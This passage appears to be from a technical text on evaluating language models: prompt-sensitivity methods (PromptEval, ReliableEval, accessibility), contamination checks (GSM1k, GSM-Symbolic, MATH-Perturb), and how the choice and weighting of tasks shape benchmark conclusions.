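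The spread across templates is harder to estimate. With 100 templates and 1,000 word problems, testing every combination takes 100,000 calls. If the developer can make only 2,000, each template gets 20 problems. A score based on 20 answers has a standard error of about 10 points, so the templates' scores would differ widely even if the templates were equally good.

PromptEval, the method that Maia Polo and colleagues introduced, uses the results from all the templates to improve the estimate for each one. It starts by deciding which combinations to run:

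1. Among the templates with the fewest calls so far, pick one at random.
2. Among the problems not yet tried with that template, pick at random from those with the fewest calls.
3. Run that combination, and repeat until the budget is gone.

With 2,000 calls, every template thus gets 20 problems and every problem gets about two templates. PromptEval then fits a statistical model in which the probability of a correct answer is

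1 / (1 + exp(−(template − difficulty)))

where "template" is a number for how well the template works and "difficulty" is a number for how hard the problem is. If a problem has difficulty −1, a template rated 0.5 gives an 82% chance of success and one rated −0.5 gives 62%. Because the model accounts for difficulty, a template does not look bad merely because it happened to get hard problems.

Finally, PromptEval estimates results for the combinations that nobody ran. Suppose a template led to 15 correct answers on its 20 problems, and the predicted probabilities of a correct answer on the other 980 sum to 700. Its estimated accuracy is (15 + 700) / 1,000, or 71.5%. Sorting the estimates for all 100 templates gives the distribution of accuracy across them. Maia Polo and colleagues suggest reading the median as typical performance, the 95th percentile as what an expert prompt writer could achieve,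 and the 5th as what a user without that skill might get.

More elaborate versions also use features of each template, such as its number of line breaks or a numerical summary of its text, so that results on one template help estimate performance on similar ones. On MMLU, BIG-Bench Hard and LMENTRY, even the simplest version estimated the distribution much better than raw averages did. In most versions, 200 calls, or about 1% of the full set of combinations on BIG-Bench Hard, were enough to estimate the median accurately, but the extremes needed more. Accurate estimates took about as many calls as two to four ordinary evaluations. The advantage over raw averages shrank when there were only 20 templates.

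Maia Polo and colleagues also ran 15 open models on MMLU with 100 templates. Averaged over all 57 subjects, scores varied little between templates, and Llama 3 70B ranked first with every template. Within a single subject, the gap between a model's best and worst template averaged around 10 points for most models. A claim about a model's general knowledge therefore depends less on the choice of template than a claim about its knowledge of one subject, such as law.

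The formula assumes that a good template helps on every problem. If a template helps with algebra and hurts with geometry, PromptEval may still estimate the template's average score well, but it will be wrong about individual problems. The result also applies only to the templates in the pool, and Maia Polo and colleagues say that choosing the pool is the main remaining difficulty.

### How many prompts give a stable result

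*ReliableEval* (Lior, Habba and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for deciding how many versions of a prompt to run. The evaluator first chooses an acceptable error, for which the paper proposes one percentage point, and an acceptable risk of exceeding it, for which it proposes 10%. The evaluator then lists the features of the prompt that can vary without changing its meaning, such as the wording of the instruction, the order of the options and the separators between them.

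Next, the evaluator runs one reference model on many versions, 100 in the original experiments, and treats the result as the truth. For each smaller number n, the evaluator takes many subsets of n versions and checks how far the average and variance of each subset's scores are from those of the full set. The evaluator then tests all the other models with the smallest n that keeps the error within the limit. The method works with any scoring rule, whereas PromptEval needs right-or-wrong scores or scores converted to that form.

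Lior and colleagues tested five of the strongest models of early 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On MMLU, the standard deviation of scores across prompt versions was below 1.5 points for four of the models and 5.6 points for the fifth. On GPQA Diamond, it ranged from 1.7 to 7.1 points. Not all of this variation comes from the prompts, because the outputs of GPT-4o and some of the other models were partly random.

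By a textbook approximation, an evaluator needs about (1.645 × standard deviation)² prompt versions to get an average within one point of the truth nine times out of ten. That is 8 versions for a standard deviation of 1.7 points and about 138 for one of 7.1. Lior and colleagues also find that the required number depends on both the model and the benchmark.

The second figure also shows a weakness in the procedure. Error is measured against the full reference set of 100 versions, so it shrinks as the subset grows and is zero by construction at n = 100. For a model that needs 138 versions, the procedure would recommend only about 58. If the recommended number is more than a small fraction of the reference set, the evaluator should enlarge that set.

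The reference run is the most expensive part, costing $420 for Llama 3.3 70B and $60 to $100 for each of the other commercially hosted models. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B needed at least as many versions as the 70B model, so an evaluator could use it to get a conservative estimate of how many versions the larger model needs.

### Accessibility: how many wordings of a question a model gets right

PromptEval and ReliableEval describe scores for a whole benchmark, while Faghih and colleagues start from individual questions. They define a question's accessibility as the probability that a model succeeds on a reasonable wording of it, and estimate this as the share of tested wordings the model answers correctly. If a model answers five of seven wordings correctly, the question's estimated accessibility is 5/7, or about 0.71.

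If a is the accessibility of a question, the chance that at least one of k random wordings succeeds is 1 − (1 − a)^k, and the chance that all of them succeed is a^k. Averaging over the questions in a benchmark gives two measures:

Access@k = average of 1 − (1 − a)^k

Reliable@k = average of a^k

Suppose model A has an accessibility of 0.5 on every question, while model B has an accessibility of 1 on half of the questions and 0 on the rest. Both models have a 50% chance of answering a random question correctly in a random wording.

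| | Average accessibility | Access@2 | Reliable@2 | Access@5 | Reliable@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| Model B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A programmer who can run tests on the model's code and try again after a failure would prefer model A. The school would prefer model B, because a pupil who gets one wrong explanation may never find out that it was wrong. Access@k is useful only where somebody can recognize a correct answer among several.

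When a model answers five of seven wordings correctly, plugging 5/7 into the formulas would be slightly inaccurate because the number of wordings is limited, so Faghih and colleagues count combinations instead. The seven wordings form 21 pairs. The model answers both wordings correctly in 10 pairs and at least one in 20, so the question contributes 10/21 to Reliable@2 and 20/21 to Access@2.

Faghih and colleagues applied this to 18 to 21 models on each benchmark, with a median of seven to ten wordings per question. MATH-500 is a selection of competition problems, TruthfulQA contains questions about common misconceptions, and BFCL tests whether a model calls software tools correctly. The figures are medians across models, calculated separately for each column.

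| Benchmark | Accuracy on original wording | Correct in every wording | Correct in at least one | Depends on wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 2.9% | 0.5% | 6.5% | 6.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 49.3% | 18.5% | 76.6% | 55.0% |
| GSM8K | 93.8% | 77.8% | 97.8% | 19.7% |
| MATH-500 | 84.0% | 68.9% | 93.4% | 23.6% |
| MMLU | 70.6% | 46.1% | 87.2% | 37.0% |
| BFCL | 74.2% | 58.2% | 84.1% | 23.5% |

Bad paraphrases may explain part of the large gap between accuracy and the share of questions answered correctly in every wording. On GSM8K, the human annotators disagreed with the automatic check on 2.3% of pairs. If the annotators were right and the errors fell at random, about 13% of questions with six paraphrases would have at least one bad paraphrase. That could account for much of the 19.7%, but only where the bad paraphrase changed the model's result. The same calculation for TruthfulQA, with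 eight paraphrases and 2.0% disagreement, gives 15%, far short of 55%.

The share of items a model answers correctly in every wording also depends on how many wordings the evaluator tries, because an additional wording can lower the share but never raise it. Reliable@5 is better for comparing results from benchmarks with different numbers of wordings.

Among 118 pairs of models whose average accessibility differed by at most two points, different models scored higher on Access@5 and Reliable@5 in 53% of cases. This is less surprising given that, for any question with accessibility a, Access@2 and Reliable@2 add up to exactly 2a, because 1 − (1 − a)² + a² = 2a. Two models with equal averages must therefore rank in opposite orders on those two measures unless they tie. The size of the differences is more informative, and both differences exceeded two points in only 11 pairs. In the most extreme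 case, on MMLU, Llama 3 8B was 10.0 points ahead of Llama 3.1 8B on Reliable@5 and 9.3 points behind on Access@5, with almost identical averages.

A change to a model can also raise its accuracy while making it less reliable across paraphrases. Faghih and colleagues switched on step-by-step "thinking" in six sizes of the Qwen3 model. On MMLU, average accuracy dropped by 3.0 points, but the share of questions answered correctly in every wording dropped by 10.9 points. For the 8B version, accuracy rose by 6.2 points while that share fell by 4.4.

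These measures can be estimated with no more prompts than an ordinary evaluation uses. On the four benchmarks with at least 600 questions, testing two wordings of half the questions estimated average accessibility, Access@2 and Reliable@2 to within five points at least 95% of the time, for every model. Five points is a wide margin for comparing models with similar scores. With three wordings of a third of the questions, estimates of Reliable@3 met the same standard for only 30% of models on MMLU and 6% on BFCL.

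### Rewording compared with asking again

Some apparent sensitivity to wording may be random variation between runs. To separate the two, Faghih and colleagues tested four models on SimpleQA, TruthfulQA and GSM8K, using seven wordings of each question and collecting five answers to each wording.

In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, answers to different wordings of a question differed in correctness more often than repeated answers to the same wording. On TruthfulQA, two answers from Qwen3 8B differed in correctness 6.6% of the time when the wording was repeated and 17.2% of the time when it changed. Bad paraphrases cannot explain this 10.6-point difference, because if 2% of paraphrases are bad, only about 4% of pairs contain one. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B on SimpleQA, where it answered only about 1% of questions correctly, leaving little room for correctness to vary.

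Using five different wordings for five attempts, instead of repeating one wording, raised Access@5 by 1.1 to 9.7 points and lowered Reliable@5 by 0.5 to 11.3 points. As an extreme example of why this happens, suppose a model always succeeds with half of the wordings and always fails with the rest. Five attempts with one wording will all succeed or all fail, while five attempts with randomly chosen wordings will nearly always include both successes and failures. Evaluators who only repeat the same prompt will therefore underestimate what a persistent user can get from the model and overestimate how dependable it is for users who phrase things differently.

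*JudgeSense* (2026) reports a similar result for AI judges. On all four tasks, rewording the judge's instructions reduced agreement by more than random variation did. The paper also found that heavy random variation makes the effect of wording look smaller, because the judge's verdicts already vary under a single wording.

A model's results can change when it is rerun on the same prompts, even if it is set to always pick its most likely next word. When Faghih and colleagues reran four models on GSM8K with this setting, 1.2% to 2.3% of results changed, which changed the estimated accessibility of 5.5% to 11.6% of questions. Before attributing a change in accessibility to a new version of a model, an evaluator should run the old version twice to see how much accessibility changes between runs.

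### What paraphrasing leaves unchanged

Paraphrases written by one AI model are also a narrow sample of language. Faghih and colleagues acknowledge that their wordings only approximate what users type, and that evaluators could weight wordings by how often people use them. Testing a model for pupils who misspell words, leave out the question or paste in half a worksheet would require a different set of prompts.

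A faithful paraphrase keeps the problem the same. For example, a baker who sells 14 loaves in the morning in the original problem still does in every paraphrase, so a model that has memorized the answer 42 may give it in every wording. Most paraphrasing methods also preserve the answer format, so mono-method bias remains.

Paraphrasing the prompt also leaves the task unchanged. In the earlier example with invented variance components, the standard error of the one-task test would fall only from 15.9 points to 14.2, even if averaging over many prompts removed every effect of format, including effects that paraphrasing cannot remove.

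## Testing with new instances of the same problem

Contamination occurs when a model has learned from test problems or close copies of them. It threatens validity because a capability claim is about problems the model has not seen. A model can answer from memory however a problem is paraphrased, so evaluators look for contamination by changing the problem itself.

### Flaws that all the instances share

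Developers train language models on huge amounts of text from the internet, where most benchmarks are freely available. They often delete passages that share long runs of words with a known benchmark, but a reworded copy can escape this filter.

Suppose the developer's model has memorized the answers to 100 of the 1,000 word problems. To score 735, it must have solved 635 of the other 900, or 70.6%, so the score overstates its accuracy on new problems by about three percentage points. Testing it on 10,000 problems from the same textbooks would not correct this if the model had memorized the same share of them.

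Problems from one source can share other flaws. Nearly every answer in GSM8K is a positive whole number, so a model can treat a fractional answer as a sign of an error. Textbook authors also reuse a few types of problem, and a model that has learned one solution for each type could solve thousands of instances. Estimating the instance variance component from problems in the same textbooks would not reveal any of these flaws.

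### One template, refilled and then edited

Evaluators can write new questions in the style of the old ones, fill a template with new names and numbers, or edit a problem so that the old solution no longer works. A longer version of the baker problem shows how the last two methods differ. As a template, it reads: "[Name] bakes [m] [items] in the morning and [k] times as many after lunch, then packs them all in boxes of [b]. How many boxes does [name] need?"

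The answer is m × (1 + k) / b. The evaluator sets a range for each variable, such as 10 to 40 for m, and requires m × (1 + k) to be divisible by b so that every box is full.

| Version | Problem | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 14 loaves, twice as many after lunch, boxes of 6 | 42 / 6 = 7 |
| First refilling | 15 bagels, three times as many after lunch, boxes of 10 | 60 / 10 = 6 |
| Second refilling | 24 rolls, four times as many after lunch, boxes of 8 | 120 / 8 = 15 |
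| Edit | As the original, but no box may mix morning and afternoon loaves | 3 + 5 = 8 |

A model that has memorized the answer 7 fails both versions with new numbers. One that has memorized the formula passes those but fails the edited problem, where the formula still gives 7. The correct answer there is 8, because the 14 morning loaves need three boxes and the 28 afternoon loaves need five.

Fresh questions take more work to produce because people have to write them, but they cover more kinds of problem than any set of templates. The new set may also be harder or easier than the old one.

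### GSM1k: fresh questions

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) tested models on GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new questions designed to match GSM8K. Human annotators looked at three GSM8K problems and, without using a language model, wrote new ones that took a given number of steps to solve. Other annotators then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer. The researchers discarded every problem on which the two answers differed, about a third of the 2,108 drafts, and later removed more to make the answers about as large as those in GSM8K.

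GSM1k was also checked against GSM8K to see whether the two sets were equally hard. Nineteen people tried to pick the one GSM1k question from a group of five, the rest from GSM8K, and succeeded 22% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. Fourteen people solved an average of 4.4 GSM1k questions and 4.1 GSM8K questions in 15 minutes. Two older models that could not have seen GSM8K in training did about equally well on both sets.

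Some models scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. Nearly all the models in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new questions, while the GPT, Claude and Gemini models showed little or no drop. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of the GSM8K test questions tended to have larger drops, with a rank correlation of 0.6. This suggests these models had partly memorized the test.

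Phi-2 still solved more than half of the new questions, although its score fell by 6 points. Zhang and colleagues conclude that contamination had inflated such scores, but that the models could still reason. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score did not drop. The researchers think it unlikely that Mistral cleaned the training data for its largest model alone, so they suspect that a strong enough model learns to solve new problems even if it has seen the test.

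### GSM-Symbolic: refilled templates

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and refilled each one 50 times. They tested 25 models on the resulting 50 sets of 100 questions. Harder versions added one or two clauses that required further calculation. Another version, GSM-NoOp, added a clause that looked relevant but did not affect the answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for five of the models.

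| Model | Original questions | Refilled | Two clauses added | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 44.8 | 22.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B (instruction-tuned) | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Llama 3 8B (instruction-tuned) | 74.0 | 74.6 | 28.3 | 18.6 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Scores also varied among the 50 refilled sets. Gemma 2 9B's best and worst scores differed by more than 12 points, and Phi-3.5-mini's by about 15. Changing only the names affected scores less than changing the numbers.

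The irrelevant clauses lowered accuracy the most. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". He has 190 kiwis, but o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesized from these results that the language models of the time could not reason logically and instead imitated reasoning steps from their training data.

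### MATH-Perturb: edits that change the solution

In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) had 12 doctoral students edit 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition math problems. The students wrote a simple and a hard version of each problem, changing as little of the text as possible. The method that solves the original problem still works on the simple version but not on the hard one.

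In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table and three of them, chosen at random, give a presentation. The probability that the three sit next to each other is 1/12. In the hard version, the presenters speak in a set order, and the second must sit beside both the first and the third. The three must therefore sit together with the second presenter in the middle, which has a third of the original probability, 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got this right in only 10 of 20 attempts, and in some of the wrong ones it treated the problem as the original and answered 1/12.

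All 18 models did worse on the hard versions than on the originals. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 94% on the originals, 95% on the simple versions and 78% on the hard ones, while GPT-4o scored 67%, 62% and 39%. Huang and colleagues also showed each model the original problem and its solution first. This helped nearly all the models on the simple versions. On the hard ones, it corrected some answers but introduced new errors, so most models gained less than 5 points.

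The results also show how memorization affects scores. MATH has a training set, which developers may use freely, and a test set. MetaMath 13B solved 32% of the original training problems, but only 7% of simple edits of those problems and 5% of the original test problems.

### Other reasons for a score to fall

A model may score lower on new instances because of sampling error rather than weaker reasoning. Each original score in *GSM-Symbolic* is based on only 100 questions. For Gemma 2 9B's original score of 87%, the usual formula gives a 95% interval of 80.4% to 93.6%, which excludes the model's average of 79.1% on the refilled questions. The Wilson interval, which is more accurate for small samples, runs from 79.0% to 92.2% and just includes that average. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* warns that the usual formula tends to badly understate uncertainty on small benchmarks.

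Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, tested the published differences and found that only three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the refilled questions, while one did significantly better. Two of those four results look doubtful because the published table seems to contain a copying error. It gives the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 7B the same score on the refilled questions, although their original scores differ, and it does the same for Llama 3 8B.

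Mirzadeh and colleagues reply that someone who understands a problem should solve every version of it, so chance should hardly affect the results. They accept that their results are not significant under their critics' assumptions. But sampling noise remains, because each problem has only one original version, and a model that can solve four fifths of all versions may happen to get that one right.

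A better control is to compare each original question with its own refillings. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the open models with a statistical model that gives each template its own difficulty. Eight showed a significant change. If refilling had no effect, about one in 20 would show a significant change by chance, so noise cannot explain all eight.

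Arithmetic errors are another possible cause, because the refilled questions contain larger numbers. In Mirzadeh and colleagues' example template, a child has between 85 and 200 bouncy balls, compared with 14 in the original. Ivanova and colleagues estimate that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three sums in this problem right 82% of the time with the published ranges and 87% with ranges closer to the original.

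Mirzadeh and colleagues checked the equations in Gemma 2 9B's answers and found 98.9% correct on GSM8K and 98.3% correct on the refilled questions. They concluded that arithmetic errors did not explain the drop in score. But if a solution has four equations and any error makes the final answer wrong, the 0.6-point difference would account for about 2 of the 8 points that the model lost.

Długosz and colleagues controlled for arithmetic in two ways. When they adjusted for the size of the numbers, only four of the eight changes remained significant. When they had the models write a short program for each problem and ran it on a computer, large numbers no longer had a significant effect. Phi-2's drop persisted when they reworded the worked examples in the prompt but disappeared when the model wrote programs, so its weakness was probably arithmetic. Reliance on learned patterns was the only explanation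 they found for the drops in Gemma 2 9B and one other model. However, those drops disappeared when they reworded the examples, and they acknowledge that the drops may reflect sensitivity to the prompt's format.

Both groups of critics treat arithmetic as separate from reasoning. That is fair if the claim is about reasoning, but a school whose tutoring application has no calculator would want to count arithmetic errors.

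New instances may also be harder. Each added calculation adds a chance of error. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will solve 86% of three-step problems and 74% of six-step problems, even if it understands both equally well. The hard edits in MATH-Perturb require more advanced mathematics by design, and *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) also notes that they make the problems more complex.

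Evaluators can control for difficulty by timing people on both sets, as Zhang and colleagues did. Huang and colleagues instead read each model's wrong answers to harder versions of problems it had solved. They attributed 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to memorized methods. These percentages come from about 20 errors, so the true share for o1-mini could be anywhere from 20% to 60%. The results still suggest that greater difficulty explains much, but not all, of the drop.

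### Ambiguous clauses and the results of 2026

An irrelevant clause can make a problem ambiguous, because a reader might reasonably assume that a question mentions five small kiwis because they should not be counted. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) tested whether this ambiguity explains models' errors, using GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, which was Anthropic's leading model at the time of the test in March. Apple had not released its GSM-NoOp questions, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new irrelevant clauses for 945 refilled questions. GPT-5.5 then judged whether each clause was irrelevant.

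With all the clauses included, the models' scores fell about as much as in 2024. On the 117 questions that passed the check, they fell by at most 2 points, which was not statistically significant. A sample of 117 is too small to rule out a drop of a few points, but large enough to rule out a drop of 30 points.

But the check may have been too strict. It excluded "though last season the same bags used to contain 8 kgs each", which most people would ignore in a question about this season's bags. One of the original problems includes today's prices and the fact that they were 10% lower last year. o1-preview wrongly took 10% off, even though the problem wasn't ambiguous. If an AI judge calls a clause ambiguous whenever models tend to misread it, the check removes real failures along with unfair questions. A second AI judge kept 36% of the clauses, compared with GPT-5.5's 12%, and the drops were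 still not significant. Having people judge the clauses would be a better control.

Changing the names and numbers in school math problems no longer causes leading models serious difficulty, and it caused GPT-4o little in 2024. Adding clearly irrelevant clauses also seems to do little harm now. These results cannot support a claim about advanced mathematics, because the problems are too easy. Edits that change the solution are a more demanding test, but the MATH-Perturb scores above are from early 2025, and models have improved so much since then that those scores are a poor guide to how models perform in late 2026.

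### Tasks in invented languages

Evaluators can also avoid contamination by inventing tasks whose answers nobody has written before. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) gave models the rules of made-up languages but no examples of correct output. They were testing the strong version of the "stochastic parrot" view, which holds that language models only reproduce superficial patterns, such as which words tend to occur together. In their tasks, those patterns usually favor a wrong answer.

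GPT-4o, OLMo 2, a version of Llama 3 without instruction training, and Qwen3 (with and without step-by-step thinking) each completed every task 50 times. A search of eight large collections of training text for 19 strings from the tasks found only one of them, in unrelated contexts.

In the first group of tasks, the models wrote stories. One prompt asked for an ordinary story, a second also listed letter pairs that are rare in English, and a third asked for a story in a language built from those pairs. If the models only repeated text from their prompts, the second and third prompts would have produced similar shares of rare pairs. In GPT-4o's stories, the median share was 0.2% with the second prompt and 57% with the third. Llama was the only model with no clear difference between these two prompts.

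In the second group of tasks, the models had to put an irrelevant extra verb, marked with the ending "-qw", beside each verb. When the instructions also required the extra verb to be unrelated in meaning, all the models chose less closely related verbs.

The third group of tasks involved translation between invented languages under about 15 rules. In one task, "-qw" marked the past tense in the first language and the future in the second, so copying the endings gave the wrong tense. All the models' answers were closer to the correct translation than random strings were, but that is a low standard. The hardest task used mainly digits and punctuation, and the correct answer shared no characters with the prompt. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the median score was 0.65 for Qwen3 with thinking, 0.06 for GPT-4o, and 0 for OLMo and Llama. Qwen3 occasionally produced a perfect translation, which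 is much stronger evidence than a partial match.

Zimmerman and colleagues conclude that the models form abstractions based on what the instructions mean, which refutes the strong parrot view. They do not claim to have shown reasoning or humanlike understanding. The models' successes support this limited conclusion well, because recalling answers or matching familiar word patterns would not produce them.

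Their conclusion about benchmarks is less secure. Models with high scores on established benchmarks struggled with these tasks. OLMo, for example, scores 87.6% on GSM8K but had no measurable success on the hardest translation. They think the most likely explanation is that at least some benchmarks lack construct validity, but the failures may have a narrower cause. Models did worst when they had to use familiar symbols in unfamiliar ways, and GSM8K was never meant to measure that skill. To show that a reasoning benchmark is invalid, researchers would first have to establish that the invented-language tasks measure the same construct.

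## How many different tasks a capability claim needs

Word problems alone cannot support a claim about mathematical reasoning, so a developer making that claim has to decide how many other tasks to add. The earlier formula calculates the uncertainty from the choice of tasks by dividing the task component by the number of tasks, which is correct only if the tasks' errors are independent. A task's error here is the gap between the model's score on it and the model's average over all the tasks the claim covers. If every task comes from a school textbook, a model trained on textbooks will score too high on all of them, and averaging the scores will not remove the excess.

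### The effective number of tasks

Suppose that n tasks have errors of equal variance v, and that the errors of any two tasks have an average correlation of r. The variance of the average error is then v × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n. The average of m independent tasks would have an error variance of v / m, so the n correlated tasks are worth only as much as

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. With r = 0.3, ten tasks count as 10 / 3.7, or 2.7. As n grows, this effective number approaches 1 / r, so no number of tasks can count as more than 3.3.

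| Correlation of errors | 5 tasks | 10 tasks | 20 tasks | 100 tasks | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 6.9 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |

How much the tasks differ matters as well as how many there are. Five tasks whose errors correlate at 0.1 give better evidence about a capability than any number of tasks whose errors correlate at 0.3.

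The formula also gives the number of tasks a claim needs. In the earlier invented example, accuracy varied across tasks with a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points (a variance component of 0.02). For the choice of tasks to contribute no more than 5 points to the standard error, the effective number of tasks has to be at least 8. Eight independent tasks would be enough. With a correlation of 0.1 between tasks, the developer would need 36. With a correlation of 0.3, the contribution could never fall below 7.7 points, however many tasks the developer used.

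Shared methods are one source of such correlations. In the example of ten multiple-choice mathematics benchmarks, each has 70 units of irrelevant variance, 30 of which come from skill with answer options. The errors of any two benchmarks therefore correlate at 0.43 (30/70), and the ten count as 2.1 independent benchmarks. When the developer converts five of them to free response, errors correlate only between benchmarks with the same format. The average correlation falls to 0.19, and the ten count as 3.7.

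An evaluator cannot get r, the correlation between the tasks' errors, from a table of scores alone, because scores also correlate when tasks measure the same capability, which is desirable. The scores on the ten multiple-choice benchmarks correlate at 0.60, and half of that correlation comes from reasoning. The table would look the same if all of it came from reasoning, which would leave the errors uncorrelated and make the benchmarks count as ten, or if none of it did, which would make them count as 1.6. To distinguish these cases, the developer has to add tasks without the feature suspected of causing shared errors, such as questions without answer options, and see whether the correlation drops.

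### Exam questions and clinical work

Medicine has many benchmarks, but they rely heavily on one kind of question. Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, object to claims that models encode clinical knowledge or reason like physicians when those claims are based on medical licensing exam questions. They tested popular medical benchmarks using real clinical data and found significant gaps in construct validity.

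A medical exam question usually describes a patient in a paragraph that contains the facts needed for the answer. A doctor has to discover those facts, often from a patient who leaves things out. If a developer tested a model on exam questions from ten countries, the question writers would have already selected the relevant facts in every set. The ten sets would cover more medicine than one, but they would all overstate the model's clinical ability for the same reason. Licensing boards can rely on such questions partly because human candidates have also trained with patients under supervision.

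Alaa and colleagues describe their experiments as a proof of concept. The experiments are better evidence that developers can check medical benchmarks against clinical data than of how much any particular score overstates a model's usefulness in a hospital.

### How broad suites choose their tasks

Single benchmarks are narrow, so researchers often combine many tasks into a suite. *ECBD* (Liu, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) traces this practice to GLUE, a 2018 set of nine English tasks meant to measure general language understanding. SuperGLUE followed a year later because many models already seemed to outperform non-experts on GLUE.

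BIG-bench went much further by inviting contributions. According to Kearns, 450 authors from 132 institutions supplied 204 tasks, on subjects ranging from physics to social bias. An open invitation brings in tasks that no small team would think of, but the suite then covers whatever the contributors happened to find interesting. In a simple average, a subject with twenty tasks has twenty times the weight of a subject with one.

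BIG-Bench Hard is a set of 23 BIG-bench tasks, chosen because no model had beaten the average human rater on them and because each had more than 100 examples and simple scoring. These rules produce a difficult test that is easy to run, but they don't make it representative of reasoning or any other capability. The requirement of simple scoring also excludes tasks such as writing a long argument.

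HELM, a suite from the same period, aimed to "assess language models in their totality". Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, point out that many HELM tasks are built around a format, such as question answering, rather than a particular ability. Liu and colleagues examined HELM, SuperGLUE and the single-task benchmark BoolQ, and found that the designers often did not justify their choices. They ask designers to define the capability first, then explain how each test item provides evidence of it and why the selected items are sufficient. Critics can also use their 20-question worksheet to examine other people's benchmarks.

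Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard combined only six benchmarks in its second version, including BIG-Bench Hard, MATH and GPQA. It had published results for 4,576 models when it stopped taking submissions in March 2025. Its creators explained that the six benchmarks did not assess newer models' reasoning or their ability to work as agents, which carry out a series of steps on their own. The evaluator METR's suite of long, mostly software tasks, discussed in the next section, is one attempt to measure such work.

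### The benchmark lottery

The choice of tasks can decide which model comes first. In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) recalculated the ranking of about 55 models for every possible selection of the eight SuperGLUE tasks. The 70 possible selections of four tasks produced six different winners and almost 60 different top-three rankings.

These counts exaggerate the problem somewhat. Six winners could mean that one model won 65 of the 70 selections and five others won once each. Many of the models were also variants of one basic design, so some probably had scores so close that sampling noise alone would have reordered them.

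Model rankings also varied by task on the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark, which has 19 image tasks in three categories: ordinary photographs, specialist images such as medical scans, and scenes that test spatial understanding. When Dehghani and colleagues ranked 32 models on each category, a different model came first in each. The average Kendall correlation between the ranking on a single task and the overall ranking was about 0.60, and for some tasks it was negative.

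On Long Range Arena, a test of models that process long inputs, the model with the best overall score did not come first on any of the five reported tasks. It won by doing fairly well on all of them. That ranking is right for a claim about all-round ability, but a buyer who needs only one of the tasks would do better with a different model.

Dehghani and colleagues also found that tasks in the same suite shared irrelevant features. By their count, seven of the eight GLUE tasks require a model to relate two or more texts, for example to judge whether one sentence follows from another. This favours models that can compare the texts directly while processing them, whatever their general understanding of language. Two of the 19 image tasks use the same pictures, one for counting objects and the other for judging distance, so those pictures count twice in the average.

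"The Benchmark Lottery" calls benchmarking a lottery because a method has to suit the tasks the community happens to have adopted before anyone will regard it as good. Reviewers then expect results on those tasks, so the original choice keeps influencing which methods researchers develop.

### Diversity against stability

Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, compare a benchmark suite to an election, with tasks as voters and models as candidates. Some suites average the scores, while others, including HELM, use only the rankings and count how often each model beats another. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining rankings can meet all of a few seemingly modest conditions, including that a new candidate should not change the order of the existing ones.

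They give an example with nine tasks. Models A and B each win ten comparisons and model C wins seven, so A and B tie for first place. The evaluator then adds model D, which loses to B on all nine tasks but to A on only six. Now B leads A by 19 wins to 16, although nothing about A or B has changed. (The paper gives A 17 wins, apparently a slip.)

For suites that average scores, Zhang and Hardt tested stability by replacing part of a task's answer key with random answers. This shrinks the differences between models on that task without changing their expected order, so it is equivalent to giving the task less weight. They searched for the weights that would change the overall ranking most. They also measured diversity on a scale from 0, where every task ranks the models identically, to 1, where the rankings are unrelated.

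On an earlier version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, diversity was 0.82, and reweighting the six tasks could reverse the order of 54% of all pairs of models. On GLUE, diversity was 0.16, and reweighting could reverse 11% of pairs. The correlation between diversity and instability was 0.96 for suites that average scores. It was 0.61 for suites that count wins, where instability was measured by adding weaker models.

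The 54% is a worst case, because the search could cut one task's weight to about a hundredth of another's. But even when every task kept at least half the weight of the heaviest, reweighting could still reverse the order of 13% of model pairs and move one model 45% of the way through the leaderboard.

The trade-off between diversity and stability is close to a mathematical necessity, because reweighting the tasks can change the overall ranking if and only if some tasks rank the models differently. Stability is therefore not a merit in itself. As Zhang and Hardt note, anyone can build a perfectly stable suite by copying one task many times, but the effective number of tasks in that suite is still one. In a diverse suite, the overall ranking depends on weights that the evaluator has to defend, for example by how often the intended users will need each task. An evaluator who cannot defend any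 set of weights would do better to report the tasks separately.

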